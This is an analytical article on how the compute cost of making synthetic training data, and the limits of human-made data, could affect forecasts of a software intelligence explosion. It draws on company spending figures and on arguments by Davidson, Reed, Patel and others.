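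At this rate, a million accepted examples would take 100 billion tokens, which Dean's 1,000 chips could write in about an hour and a half at the slow setting. The computing power needed becomes substantial at a much larger scale. Dean guessed that in 2024 OpenAI had GPT-4o write 500 trillion tokens and kept about one in 16 after grading them, and had a larger model write another 5 trillion, all of which it kept. He estimated that this work occupied a fifth of OpenAI's chips for a year. Training on the 35 trillion tokens the company kept would have taken about 4% of the year's computation, a fifth as much as making them.

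The formula leaves out the computing power used for checking. If an example of good AI research includes a half-hour experiment on one GPU, then by Dean's figures the experiment takes more chip time than writing 100,000 tokens. Data for teaching AI research may therefore take much more computing power to make than data for teaching maths.

### What companies report

Transformer has reported claims that companies use most of their research and development (R&D) compute for producing data and internal research rather than final training runs, and that data generation takes about 20% of compute. The first claim has good evidence, at least for training runs, but the second is a guess.

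The evidence for the first comes from Denain and Wu, who compared what three companies spent on R&D compute with the estimated cost of the final training runs, including post-training, for the models the companies released. OpenAI's figures came from press reports, while MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, published theirs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final training runs |
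|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The OpenAI total is rough. Epoch AI explains that it comes from documents investors saw in September 2024, which included projections for the last months of the year. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI took that to mean two years and counted $2 billion for research.

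These uncertainties are too small to overturn the result. Most of OpenAI's final training cost came from GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI thinks used 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. At the top of all three ranges, the run would have cost about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the company's R&D compute. MiniMax comes closest to overturning it, because nobody knows how much computation its video model Hailuo 02 took. If that model cost $51 million, the top of Denain and Wu's range, and the other models cost what they estimated, final runs would make up about 48% of the total.

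The shares are of spending, not calculations. Since experiments use chips less fully, final runs must account for a larger share of calculations than of spending. OpenAI's figure is also old. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, and reinforcement learning has grown since 2024.

Denain and Wu did not try to divide up the remaining spending, which covers experiments, basic research, synthetic data and unreleased models. Their results are therefore compatible with a data share of 5% or 50%.

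### Where the 20% comes from

The 20% figure probably goes back to Dean's forecast. He called that part of the forecast "a best guess not an informed forecast", based on public reports and his own expectations about companies' priorities. The table shows how he thought a leading company would divide its chips.

| Use | 2024 | Last quarter of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 6% |
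| Experiments | 4% | 35% |
| Making data | 20% | 22% |
| Training runs | 40% | 20% |
| Serving customers and monitoring | 35% | 17% |

Dean's percentages are shares of all the company's compute, including the chips that serve customers. The relevant figure for models of a software intelligence explosion is data's share of the chips available for AI development. Dean's guess puts that share at about 31% in 2024 and 27% at the end of 2027.

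Dean's breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 compute fits badly with Denain and Wu's results. He put the total at $5.4 billion and assigned 40% of that, or $2.2 billion, to training runs, whereas they estimated that the runs behind released models cost about $0.5 billion. Either OpenAI spent around $1.7 billion on training that led to no release, or Dean's figure for training is too high and his 4% for experiments is too low. If those figures are wrong, his figure for data could easily be wrong too.

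The steady share for data also depends on rapid growth in hardware. In Dean's scenario, the company's chips increase 60-fold between 2024 and late 2027, so the computing power used to make data rises about 65-fold. Without more efficient software, a company with a fixed stock of chips could not achieve that increase, whatever share it chose.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least 66% of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, compared with at least 51% a year earlier. The filing does not break down the R&D compute, but if making data took 20% of the $8.95 billion, it would have cost about $1.8 billion in six months.

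In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic lists compute allocation as one of three things it will measure. The company found that about 6% of its AI research compute went to safety work in a sample week in July, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. That figure divides research by purpose, so it doesn't show how much compute went to making data. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job in GPU-hours, along with details of the model and data involved. Such a log could show how much compute goes to making data if companies labelled those jobs separately.

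Published figures for the compute used by reinforcement learning vary widely. It took only 1.4% of the GPU-hours spent on the Indian-language model. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, Epoch AI puts it at 1% to 30% of the base model's compute. In their main text, Denain and Wu assumed that chips run at 5% to 20% of top speed during reinforcement learning, but their appendix uses 1% to 10%. At the lower range, the same calculations would take at least twice as much chip time.

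### An illustrative budget

Nobody outside the companies knows the real share, but an example can show how much it matters. Suppose a company with a fixed stock of chips goes from using none of them to make data to using 20%, and cuts every other use in proportion. Training the next system on 80% of the usual chips takes 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, times as long, so a 90-day run becomes about 113 days.

Research slows down less. In Forethought's August 2025 paper, the median values are 0.5 for α, the weight of labour in research, and 0.6 for λ, which reflects crowding. The pace of progress is then proportional to experiment compute raised to the power 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. If only experiments lose chips,

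0.8^0.3 = 0.935

and research slows by about 6%. If the AI researchers lose a fifth of their chips too, a fifth fewer of them can work. The pace then depends on the power 0.6:

0.8^0.6 = 0.875

Research slows by about 12%.

These losses would not change Davidson and Houlden's forecast much. They would lower the median initial speed-up from 8 to about 7.5 or 7. In the simple calculation that ignores feedback, the chance of at least three years of progress in one year would fall from about 60% to 58% or 56%.

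The loss in research is sensitive to α. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. By the second answer, agents multiply the work of each remaining person by 1 ÷ 0.6, or 1.67. Giving up 30% of compute is an even trade if

1.67^α × 0.7^(1 − α) = 1

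which makes α about 0.41. Dean's forecast gives experiments nearly six times as many chips as the AI researchers. In the growth equation, that would be the best division if α were about 0.15. A 20% cut in experiment compute would slow research by about 8% with the first value and 11% with the second, instead of 6%. The survey is only indirect evidence, but both figures suggest that experiments matter more than Davidson and Houlden assumed.

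The example may also exaggerate the loss. Companies already used some of their compute to make data during the years from which Davidson and Houlden estimated the pace of progress, so their forecast includes that effect. Only an increase in the share of compute used for data would slow the loop further.

### Does better software make data cheaper?

Efficiency gains also apply to making data. If new software halves the computation a model needs to write each token, the company can make the same data on half the chips. Falling prices suggest that such gains come quickly. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises a report which found that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology. But part of that fall comes from better hardware, which would not help on a fixed stock of chips.

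But a better successor may need more data, and a larger model takes more computing power to run. Under the rule of 20 tokens per weight, software that processes text 1,000 times as efficiently lets the company train a model with about 32 times as many weights on about 32 times as much text. If a model of that size also writes the data, the work grows by 32 × 32, or about 1,000 times. The gain in efficiency cancels this increase, so making data takes the same share of chips as before.

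Under these assumptions, the share rises only if the company has to generate more tokens for each one it keeps. If it always chooses problems that its current model solves one time in ten, p stays the same as the model improves. The length of an attempt is less likely to stay the same, since a system that can work on a project for days will learn most from projects that take days. Condensing a longer attempt into a short example increases the computing power used per token of training data.

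Other changes would lower the share. If AI researchers find a learning algorithm that needs a tenth as many examples, the company can make a tenth as much data. A smaller predecessor can also write the data for a larger successor. It is unknown whether these savings outweigh the longer attempts.

### If each generation needs a larger share

Suppose that, after all efficiency gains, the data for each new system takes 1.5 times as many chip-hours to make as the data for the last. The company starts by using 20% of its computing power to make data, and it tries to keep the same schedule. The table compares each generation with the same generation at a company that uses no computing power to make data.

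| Generation | Share of chips making data | Length of a 90-day training run | Pace of research, if only experiments lose chips | Pace of research, if AI researchers lose chips too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 113 days | 94% | 87% |
| 2 | 30% | 129 days | 90% | 81% |
| 3 | 45% | 164 days | 84% | 70% |
| 4 | 68% | 277 days | 71% | 51% |
| 5 | 101% | – | – | – |

By the fifth generation, making the data alone would take slightly more chips than the company has. The company would have to postpone the next system or accept less data. Training is affected earlier than research, because training speed falls in proportion to the number of chips used for it.

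A slower rise in the share of chips making data could still stop progress from accelerating. At Davidson and Houlden's median values, each doubling of software raises the pace of progress by only about 3.5%. If the chips available for research fall by 5.6% with each doubling, the pace stays constant. After ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, the share of chips making data would have risen from 20% to about 55%. Any faster rise would slow progress. If only experiments lose chips, the share could reach 75% before progress slowed.

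If returns to research are higher, with r at 2 instead of 1.2, the share of computing power spent on making data could reach about 86% over the same thousandfold gain without stopping acceleration, even if the AI researchers also lose chips. These thresholds leave out the gradual fall in r as software approaches its limits, so a smaller rise in the share would be enough to stop acceleration in Davidson and Houlden's full simulation.

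### Thinking longer or training more

A company can also reduce its need for training, and so for data, by letting a finished model think longer. According to figures in the 2023 review of post-training techniques, each tenfold increase in running costs replaced roughly a threefold to ninefold increase in training compute.

Training uses computing power once, while longer thinking uses it on every task. More training is therefore usually the better choice for a system that will do a great many tasks, and longer thinking for one that will do only a few. Faster progress favours longer thinking, because a system replaced after six weeks has less time to make up for the computing power used in a long training run than one that works for a year.

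In the earlier example, the model writes 100,000 tokens to find one good solution. If its successor learns to give such solutions in 1,000 tokens, it saves 99,000 tokens on each similar problem. A company that makes a million examples would save as many tokens as it used to write them after about a million similar tasks. An AI company could do that many routine programming tasks in a short time. AI research offers fewer chances to save tokens this way, because researchers rarely need to solve the same problem twice, and the saving depends on whether the successor learns something that applies to new problems.

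If the successor does not generalise that well, the company can give it more time to think instead of making more data. But a system that thinks ten times as long on each task completes a tenth as many tasks on the same chips. During an explosion, this would cut research labour to a tenth, which halves the pace of research in the growth equation at its median values.

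## Does running out of human-made data slow the loop or stop it?

Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion extrapolate from years in which people kept giving AI companies better training data. In a September 2026 Forethought article, Davidson expects that supply to fall short in quality and coverage once AI does the research. He would be surprised if these two shortages made an explosion take more than twice as long, and he does not expect them to stop progress from accelerating. The second prediction holds only if the shortages cause about the same difficulty with each improvement.

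### Data better than any expert's

Davidson uses "human-quality ceiling" to mean the best data that a company can easily get from human experts or from things they have built. Examples include a recording of an expert designing a machine-learning experiment step by step and a task in which AI has to rebuild complex software that people wrote. A good undergraduate's work falls below the ceiling, while a future superintelligence's would be above it. Davidson admits that the concept is vague.

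So far, companies have improved their data by bringing it closer to this ceiling. They filter out bad text, make variations on good examples, and pay experts for new ones. According to press reports that Davidson cites, OpenAI paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for training. Mechanize, a start-up, turns existing software into reinforcement learning environments. In each case, the company extracts quality that already exists in somebody's head or in a finished product.

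Above the ceiling, there is no human-made data left to extract, so AI would have to write demonstrations better than any in its training data, using methods such as iterated distillation and amplification. It would also have to design tasks that teach it to write better software than any that exists. Davidson thinks this is possible because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A human expert can set a problem she can't solve, as long as she can recognise a correct solution. If the AI finds one, the record of how it did so is better than any human demonstration. Davidson expects a single slowdown when data quality passes the ceiling, after which progress continues.

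He adds that data in many areas has been nearing the ceiling for some time. If software progress in those areas has not slowed, which he finds plausible, the effect is probably small. However, Transformer reports that AI companies' spending on outside data rose to billions of dollars a year within two years. Steady progress on a fast-rising budget could mean that data is still easy to improve, or that each improvement costs more than the last.

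### Techniques that nobody has written about

The second obstacle comes from the uneven abilities Davidson expects AI to have when an explosion begins. He puts the start at "AI-human parity", when a company would make as much research progress with only its AI as with only its human researchers. By then, he expects AI to be faster, more numerous and more knowledgeable than people, but still to need far more data to learn a new skill. Today's language models train on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person takes in over a lifetime.

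An AI like this could match human researchers largely because people have written so much about current methods. It learned about the transformer from millions of blog posts, tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it. If AI invented a replacement, no such material would exist for the new method. Davidson compares this to general relativity, which physicists understand far better now than Einstein did in 1917. AI might match people at using existing techniques but do worse than them with techniques it invented. He calls the resources needed to close this gap the "paradigm tax".

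AI could write up each new technique and add the write-up to the next system's training data. Davidson thinks this would help only a little, because a system that learns slowly would need many varied examples of the technique in use. AI could generate these, but that would take work that today's research doesn't require. Models trained only on synthetic data often do worse than models trained on a mixture of synthetic and human data. A company could avoid this work by ignoring promising new techniques, but that would also slow progress.

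Davidson expects companies to overcome the tax by finding better ways for AI to learn. Eventually AI would pick up new techniques faster than people do, because thousands of copies could practise at once. The tax would be largest at the start, when the loop is weakest. By his rough calculation, software progress at parity would be about three times as fast as before, or a little less.

Davidson's definition of parity could hide the problem. He measures it over a year's worth of progress at the 2020–25 pace, so that an AI that starts quickly and later gets stuck still counts as reaching parity. An AI could reach parity while working mostly with inherited techniques, then fall behind human researchers once it had replaced those techniques with its own.

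One reader of the article raised a stronger objection. A researcher has to learn from the few examples available at each stage to keep good research taste as a field changes, so the reader thought there was a good chance that progress could not accelerate on fixed chips until AI learned about as efficiently as people do. Davidson partly answers this in a footnote, where he expects people to keep doing the parts of research for which there is little data. Without them, AI could get by with constant checking and very long thinking, but this would be "a major drag". If he is right, human judgement could still limit the pace early in an explosion, whereas the 2025 models assume that AI has already replaced every human researcher.

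### How much past progress came from better data?

The more past progress depended on improving human data, the more a forecast that extrapolates it would overestimate progress once that data reaches its limit. Davidson suspects that the dependence was large, and Beren Millidge argued the same in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). He pointed out that Alibaba's Qwen3 models have almost the same design and training method as Meta's older Llama 2 but perform far better, and he attributed nearly all of the difference to larger data sets that match the skills developers test. Millidge offered no detailed evidence, but he suggested training models with an old recipe and a new one, each on both old and new data, to see where the gains come from.

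Researchers ran a version of this experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public recipe for building a model and one public collection of text, then trained combinations of the two from scratch and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text was worth 12 times as much computation, while replacing the recipe was worth 3.7 times as much. Replacing both was worth about 15 times as much, far less than the 44 times expected from multiplying the two gains.

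The largest of these training runs used 10^19 calculations, about two million times fewer than GPT-4's. Small models gain a lot from carefully chosen text because they can store little, while large models may do better with more text of lower quality. Most of the newer collections are selections from the same archive of web pages, so the improvement has to end eventually. The researchers left out synthetic data and data written by experts, so they could not measure the gains from the kinds of data that companies now spend the most on.

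A second study supports the opposite conclusion. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency that Epoch AI had estimated for 2012 to 2023, and reconstructed about 3,360-fold of it. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the reconstructed gain came from two changes: the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of text. Both help more as training runs get larger. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that choosing better data gave a gain of threefold or less, but left it out of their total because the figure was too uncertain.

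The results can both be right because Gundlach and colleagues measured how well models predict text, while the other researchers measured test scores. Text that teaches reasoning can raise a test score without making a model much better at predicting ordinary web pages. Test scores are probably more relevant to research ability, though developers can also raise them by choosing data with the tests in mind.

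Steven Byrnes examined a smaller case in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, and the program nanochat can now train a model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. Byrnes guessed that this 600-fold saving came from hardware that was 6 times cheaper, learning algorithms that were 5 times better, engineering that was 2.5 times better, and data that was 8 times better. On a logarithmic scale, data would account for about 45% of the software gain. He stressed that he was not an expert.

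| Estimate | Measure | Gain from better data | Gain from other software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment on Patel's website | Test scores of small models, 2019 to 2025 | 12 times | 3.7 times |
| Byrnes | Cost of matching GPT-2, over seven years | 8 times (a guess) | 12.5 times (a guess) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Prediction of text, up to 2023 | 3 times or less, left out of the total | 3,360 times |

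Anson Ho reviewed this evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and concluded that better data and larger training runs both matter a great deal. He noted that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, have fairly similar designs. Yet his best guess of tenfold software progress a year would imply a millionfold gain between them. He thought training on another model's output might explain part of that gain. DistilBERT, for example, kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of its training computation. But a model trained this way needs a better model to learn from, so the method reduces the computation needed for existing abilities more than it creates the new ones an explosion would require.

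The experiment on Patel's website gives a rough range for data's share of the gains in training efficiency. Better data raised efficiency 1.5-fold a year. That is about 38% of Epoch AI's threefold yearly trend for pretraining, on a logarithmic scale, and about 66% of the combined gains from changing data and recipes separately in the experiment.

It is less clear how much the estimates of r, the returns to software research, reflect better data. Davidson and Houlden started from image-recognition systems, which researchers usually compare on a standard set of training images, so better data probably mattered less there. They then raised their estimate to allow for post-training, which depends heavily on data. Ho and Whitfill, who estimated r from language models, acknowledged in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that their measure of research effort had no separate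 term for data.

### The constant-handicap argument

Davidson replies that both obstacles make every step harder by roughly the same amount. In his example, without a shortage of data, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. With the shortage, the steps might take six months and one and a half. The explosion takes 50% longer, but the second step is still four times as fast as the first.

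He argues that above the human-quality ceiling, neither the first improvement nor the second can draw on good human data. This makes both harder, but it gives no reason for the second to be harder than the first. The same applies to the paradigm tax, since each new paradigm starts without human writing about it.

Eth and Davidson's toy example, in which AI workers write papers that make their own software more efficient, gives a way to test this. Each doubling of efficiency takes 75% as long as the last, starting from two months, and the total is eight months. If every doubling takes 50% longer, the first takes three months and each is still 75% as long as the one before:

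3 + 2.25 + 1.69 + … = 3 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 12 months

Davidson's argument is correct if the handicap is constant. If it instead starts at 50% and grows, data problems lengthen the first doubling by a factor of 1.5, the second by a larger factor, and so on.

| Effect of data problems on each doubling | First four doublings, in months | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 | Runaway after 8 months |
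| Multiply its length by 1.5 | 3, 2.3, 1.7, 1.3 | Runaway after 12 months |
| Multiply by 1.5, then 20% more each time | 3, 2.7, 2.4, 2.2 | Runaway after 30 months |
| Multiply by 1.5, then a third more each time | 3, 3, 3, 3 | Constant pace |
| Multiply by 1.5, then 50% more each time | 3, 3.4, 3.8, 4.3 | Progress slows down |
| Add one month | 3, 2.5, 2.1, 1.8 | Speeds up towards one doubling a month |

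The threshold is a third because the toy example accelerates sharply. Davidson and Houlden's simulation accelerates much less. At their median values, each doubling is only about 3% shorter than the one before, so a handicap that grows by 3.5% per doubling is enough to cancel the acceleration. In a typical run, then, a handicap that started from nothing and compounded to 41% over ten doublings would remove the acceleration, even though a constant 50% handicap would not.

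A constant slowdown can also matter more than the acceleration it leaves intact. In Davidson and Houlden's median run, the pace of progress has risen by only about 12% by the time r falls to 1, after about six doublings. Slowing every step by 50% would have an effect several times larger than that gain.

If the handicap applies from the start, it would cut the headline forecast's median initial speed-up from 8 to about 5.3. In the simple calculation that ignores feedback, the chance of at least three years of progress in one year would fall from about 60% to 46%, and the chance of at least ten years from 17% to 2%. If every step took twice as long, the upper end of what Davidson expects, these chances would fall to about 35% and zero. So a shortage of human-made data could remove most of the extreme outcomes without changing whether progress accelerates.

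### Would the handicap stay constant?

Davidson's argument compares two steps that both come after AI passes the human-quality ceiling. Between full automation and that point, the handicap would probably grow. Skills would reach the ceiling at different times, since AI is likely to surpass the best human examples in programming well before research judgement. The paradigm tax would also build up. The first technique that AI invents might be a variation on the transformer, so most human writing would still help, but little of it would after a dozen inventions that build on one another.

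Such a handicap would level off once human data no longer helped at all. But if it grew from nothing to the point of doubling each step's length over ten doublings of software, it would lengthen steps by about 7% per doubling, twice the rate the median run could offset. By the time it levelled off, r would already have fallen below 1, so progress would not accelerate afterwards. If r started at 2, the loop could offset growth of about 11% per doubling at first, and progress would still accelerate. Davidson's claim is therefore much more likely to hold for a strong loop than for one barely above the threshold.

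A footnote in the Forethought article suggests the effect might go the other way. If data gets gradually harder to improve as it approaches the ceiling, companies have already been facing this difficulty for years, and past estimates of r include it. Above the ceiling the difficulty would stop growing, so r would be higher than those estimates. Companies are paying increasing amounts for expert data, which fits this account. Davidson still leans towards a single slowdown, because he sees making data from scratch as a different kind of activity from extracting it.

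Both versions assume that AI-made data keeps improving in response to research as human data did. If it improved less, the handicap would grow without levelling off. In the toy example, suppose better data had supplied half of every doubling and then stopped improving. The company would have to do two doublings' worth of research to get one. It would need 5 papers for the next doubling, then 11.25, then 25.3. With one, two and then four workers, these would take 5, 5.6 and 6.3 months, so progress would slow.

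Davidson reasons this way about hardware. He accepts that slower progress in algorithms on fixed chips would mean fewer doublings of software for each doubling of total research, which would lower r and could block an explosion. For data, he instead assumes that slower progress raises the research needed for every doubling of software by the same factor, which leaves r unchanged. Either account could be right.

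If r is 1.2, the software gains from each doubling of research can fall by a sixth before the loop stops accelerating. If data supplied 38% of past gains, AI-made data would therefore have to yield at least 56% as much improvement per doubling of research as human-made data did. If data supplied 66%, it would have to yield about 75% as much. These figures apply only if r fully reflects past improvements in data, which is doubtful because the estimate of r began with image recognition.

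In areas where a computer can check answers, AI-made data may well pass this test, as AlphaZero's games against itself did. Ho and Whitfill suggest that AI could improve data by checking and filtering it, writing more varied problems, and building better reinforcement learning environments. According to *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt noted that automated researchers could test many past improvements to text collections by training models on different data and comparing them.

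There is much less evidence for research judgement and for techniques that nobody has written about. No published experiment has trained successive generations of AI on a technique that the AI itself invented, so the size of the paradigm tax is unknown. The constant-handicap argument seems most plausible for programming and mathematics, and least certain for the skills needed to choose which experiments to run.

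### Skills that nobody has recorded

Reed, the former GovAI researcher, thinks the data needed to teach research skills would take months or years to collect. He gave Transformer the example of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. In his example, every employee would wear a camera, narrate the job, and answer the AI's questions. Reed suspects that a company would need months of these recordings to begin, that the first attempt wouldn't work, and that people would then need more time to learn how to use this new kind of data. He thinks many small delays like these could stretch an AI takeoff by several years. He also expects automated researchers to be weakest at inventing new paradigms.

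Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that better learning algorithms might not help, because for most tasks the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the task. A system that learns a thousand times more from each example still learns nothing if there are no examples. Programming is an exception, because the finished code is itself the work. Reed thinks AI is in the same position on most other tasks as it would have been on programming if the internet had never existed. He also doubts that language models have become much better at learning from little data, since much of their improvement seems to have come from better data.

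AI research falls somewhere between the two. Companies have the code, results and papers, but rarely a record of why a researcher abandoned one idea and kept another. Reed's essay is mainly about whether automated research would lead to superhuman ability in other fields, and most of his examples come from outside AI. TSMC is a poor example here because a software intelligence explosion does not depend on making more chips.

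A company could record its own researchers more easily than it could record a chip factory, and it could start before AI had taken over their jobs. The need for these recordings would then delay the start of the loop without slowing it later. Davidson accepts that the need for data might delay full automation significantly, and suggests that companies may have to record researchers' screens. After full automation, the AI systems doing the research can log every step of their work. Reed's argument would then apply mainly to skills that neither people nor AI had yet learned.

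His delays would be more damaging if they recurred inside the loop, because faster research does not shorten a month of recording. In the last row of the table above, each doubling takes an extra month, so software can never double more than once a month, however good the AI becomes. After 11 months it has doubled only five times, and the runaway never happens. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, software initially doubles every 11 days, so an extra month per doubling would make early progress nearly four times slower. In practice, a company would probably need new recordings only occasionally, and it could continue other research while collecting them.

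The supply of experts is a similar limit. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds reinforcement learning environments for several leading AI companies. Some of these environments train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads. Designing these tasks takes people skilled at attacking AI systems, and McIntyre told Transformer that there are "only so many" of the best to hire. He said the same shortage exists in many other fields, and that a company that tries to go too fast will "just produce slop".

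Mechanize's *Sweatshop data is over* likewise describes experts' unwritten knowledge as the bottleneck to further progress. Both firms sell environments that depend on human experts, so they have a commercial interest in this view. But Epoch AI also describes making tasks and environments as a key bottleneck, and cites a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year.

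According to Reed, Mechanize has described each environment as a week's work for one engineer on a single observed weakness in a leading model. At that rate, a thousand engineers could build about 50,000 environments a year. If software progress became eight times as fast and each doubling needed as many new environments as before, the company would need eight thousand engineers. It could not hire and train that many experts in a few weeks.

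AI would therefore have to build most of the environments. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro just one more RL scale* judged that the AI systems of its day would struggle to build good ones mostly on their own, and saw no reason to expect them to suddenly become able to. It also noted that AI making its own training environments could in principle speed up progress in the same way as AI doing research. The 2025 models assume full automation only of an AI company's own researchers, and many of the people who build environments work for outside suppliers, so this assumption does not settle whether AI could build the environments.

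## Does the loop need data from outside AI research?

Sceptics who argue that an intelligence explosion needs real-world data make one of two claims. Some think AI could not keep improving at AI research without data from other kinds of work, so the loop would stall. Others think the loop could run inside a data centre, but the resulting AI would know little about most jobs and take years to learn them.

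In the September 2026 Forethought article, Davidson separates these claims by dividing future progress into three phases. In the first, companies scale up today's methods until AI matches people at AI research. In the second, the software intelligence explosion, AI improves very quickly at AI research and perhaps much more slowly at other work. In the third, broad deployment, AI learns thousands of particular jobs from data on each one.

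Davidson expects companies to supplement the loop's AI research data with tasks in maths, cybersecurity and software engineering, which teach skills that carry over to AI research, and with tasks that teach general abilities such as using a computer and managing a long project. These tasks are digital, so companies could have AI practise them at scale without first deploying it across the economy.

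### Can AI get better at research without wider data?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has doubted that the loop would get far. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) called it "super implausible" that automated researchers would discover how to learn like a person while they lacked "the basic learning capabilities that children have". He noted that AI companies pay for training environments that teach models to use Excel and make PowerPoint slides, skills an automated AI researcher doesn't need. If the companies expected such researchers to solve learning soon, he argued, they would have no reason to teach office skills one at a time.

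This is weak evidence, because office skills also earn money now. Patel gives that explanation in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026). A model learns a skill once and then uses it in billions of sessions, so even very wasteful training can be profitable. He no longer calls the plan implausible, but he leaves open whether AI that learns inefficiently could solve the remaining research problems.

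Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimates Davidson and Houlden used to illustrate six years of progress, thinks the loop could probably start without efficient learning and then produce it. In a comment on an earlier essay by Patel for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he expected AI to take over AI research before it learned as efficiently as the best people. It could compensate with huge numbers of practice tasks, heavy computation and the ability to share one copy's learning with all the others. He put a lifetime of human thought at about 3 × 10^23 calculations and expected companies soon to use 10^27 in a training run, over 3,000 times as many. An AI that learned as much as a person from the same computation would therefore become far more capable than any person almost immediately. Greenblatt added that the gain would come more slowly if efficient learning took much more computation per example, which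 would matter a great deal if the stock of chips were fixed.

Results from current agents partly support each side. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 beat human researchers' ideas on problems with a score, but failed at two open-ended research projects. Either way, Patel's objection is about the ability to learn, and it isn't clear that records from hospitals or law firms would provide that.

In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (Epoch AI, 2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett give a different reason why the loop might need the outside world. They say that research needs data as well as thinking, and that much of the data in AI research comes from experiments, which run on chips. They cite an estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. If the same figure applied to researchers and experiments, and the two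 began with equal weight, even unlimited AI labour could raise research input only about fivefold without more experiments. To go further, the company would need more chips. Erdil and Barnett think AI could speed up chip production only if companies deployed it throughout the semiconductor supply chain and probably more widely.

Their argument supports the first claim only indirectly, because the loop would need outside work for hardware, not for training data. They also acknowledge that nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research.

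### Why other jobs might take much longer

The first argument for the second claim is that today's models need a lot of data for each skill. Reinforcement learning strengthens only solutions that a model already produces occasionally, so companies first have to show the model good examples. Patel expects this to take "mind-stretching amounts" of expert demonstrations in every field. He cites data suppliers' advertisements seeking people to turn old documents into polished Word files or write realistic legal reports for company mergers. He says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, and the model then attempts each practice task hundreds or thousands of times.

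People learn from far less data than AI does. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to drive a car. Patel says that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even if the teenager's first 16 years count as preparation. A person can learn within hours to control a robot arm remotely, but AI trained on millions of hours of recorded demonstrations still can't do complex, open-ended work with one.

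Larger models would not close this gap. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, which measured how model size and training data trade off, fitted its results with a formula:

prediction error = E + A ÷ N^0.34 + B ÷ D^0.28

The formula treats a model's error as a constant plus a size term, which shrinks as the model gets more weights, and a data term, which shrinks as it trains on more text. When size and text are in the best proportion, the size term is about 0.82 times as large as the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large for the same error. It would therefore need about 8.5 times less text (1.82^(1/0.28)), which Patel rounds to 10. People learn from thousands to a million times less data than AI, so he concludes that they must learn in a different way.

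In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even a good learning loop runs slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. Their example is the self-driving car, whose developers could expand each round of driving only as far as safety allowed. Cruise, which was more aggressive than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind.

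Suppose a company needs a billion miles of driving data and starts with a thousand. If each version of its driving system can safely drive ten times as far as the last, the company needs six rounds of expansion. If each can drive only twice as far, it needs about 20. If the system could learn from a thousandth of the data, the company would still need three rounds in the first case and about ten in the second. Better sample efficiency therefore shortens the process much less than it reduces the data needed, because the miles multiply with each round.

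Narayanan and Kapoor add that much of the knowledge in organisations is unwritten and some of it is private. The learning loop may therefore have to run separately in each industry, or even each organisation. Narayanan wrote in slides for the World Bank that AI has finished learning from the internet and "needs to learn by doing".

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed accepts that AI may automate its own research but makes the most direct case that this would not quickly produce general superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. Reed argues that an AI isolated in a data centre could judge its progress in politics or business only by tests, and could become excellent at the tests without improving at either. He also doubts that simulation would help. Borrowing from the economist Friedrich Hayek, he argues that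 information about what people want doesn't exist until they choose, so no simulator could contain it.

### A better learner

Davidson accepts that today's methods would need an enormous amount of data for each job. His reply is that nobody would have to use today's methods after a software intelligence explosion. AI that had become superhuman at AI research would have designed something that learns a job from as little data as a person needs, or less. He describes four ways to get there:

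- **Better training algorithms** could learn more from each example. Davidson is unsure whether these alone would match people.
- **In-context learning** lets a model learn from material in front of it without changing its weights. He thinks reaching the human level would require models to reason in their own internal representations instead of words.
- **Synthetic data** could turn a few real examples into many.
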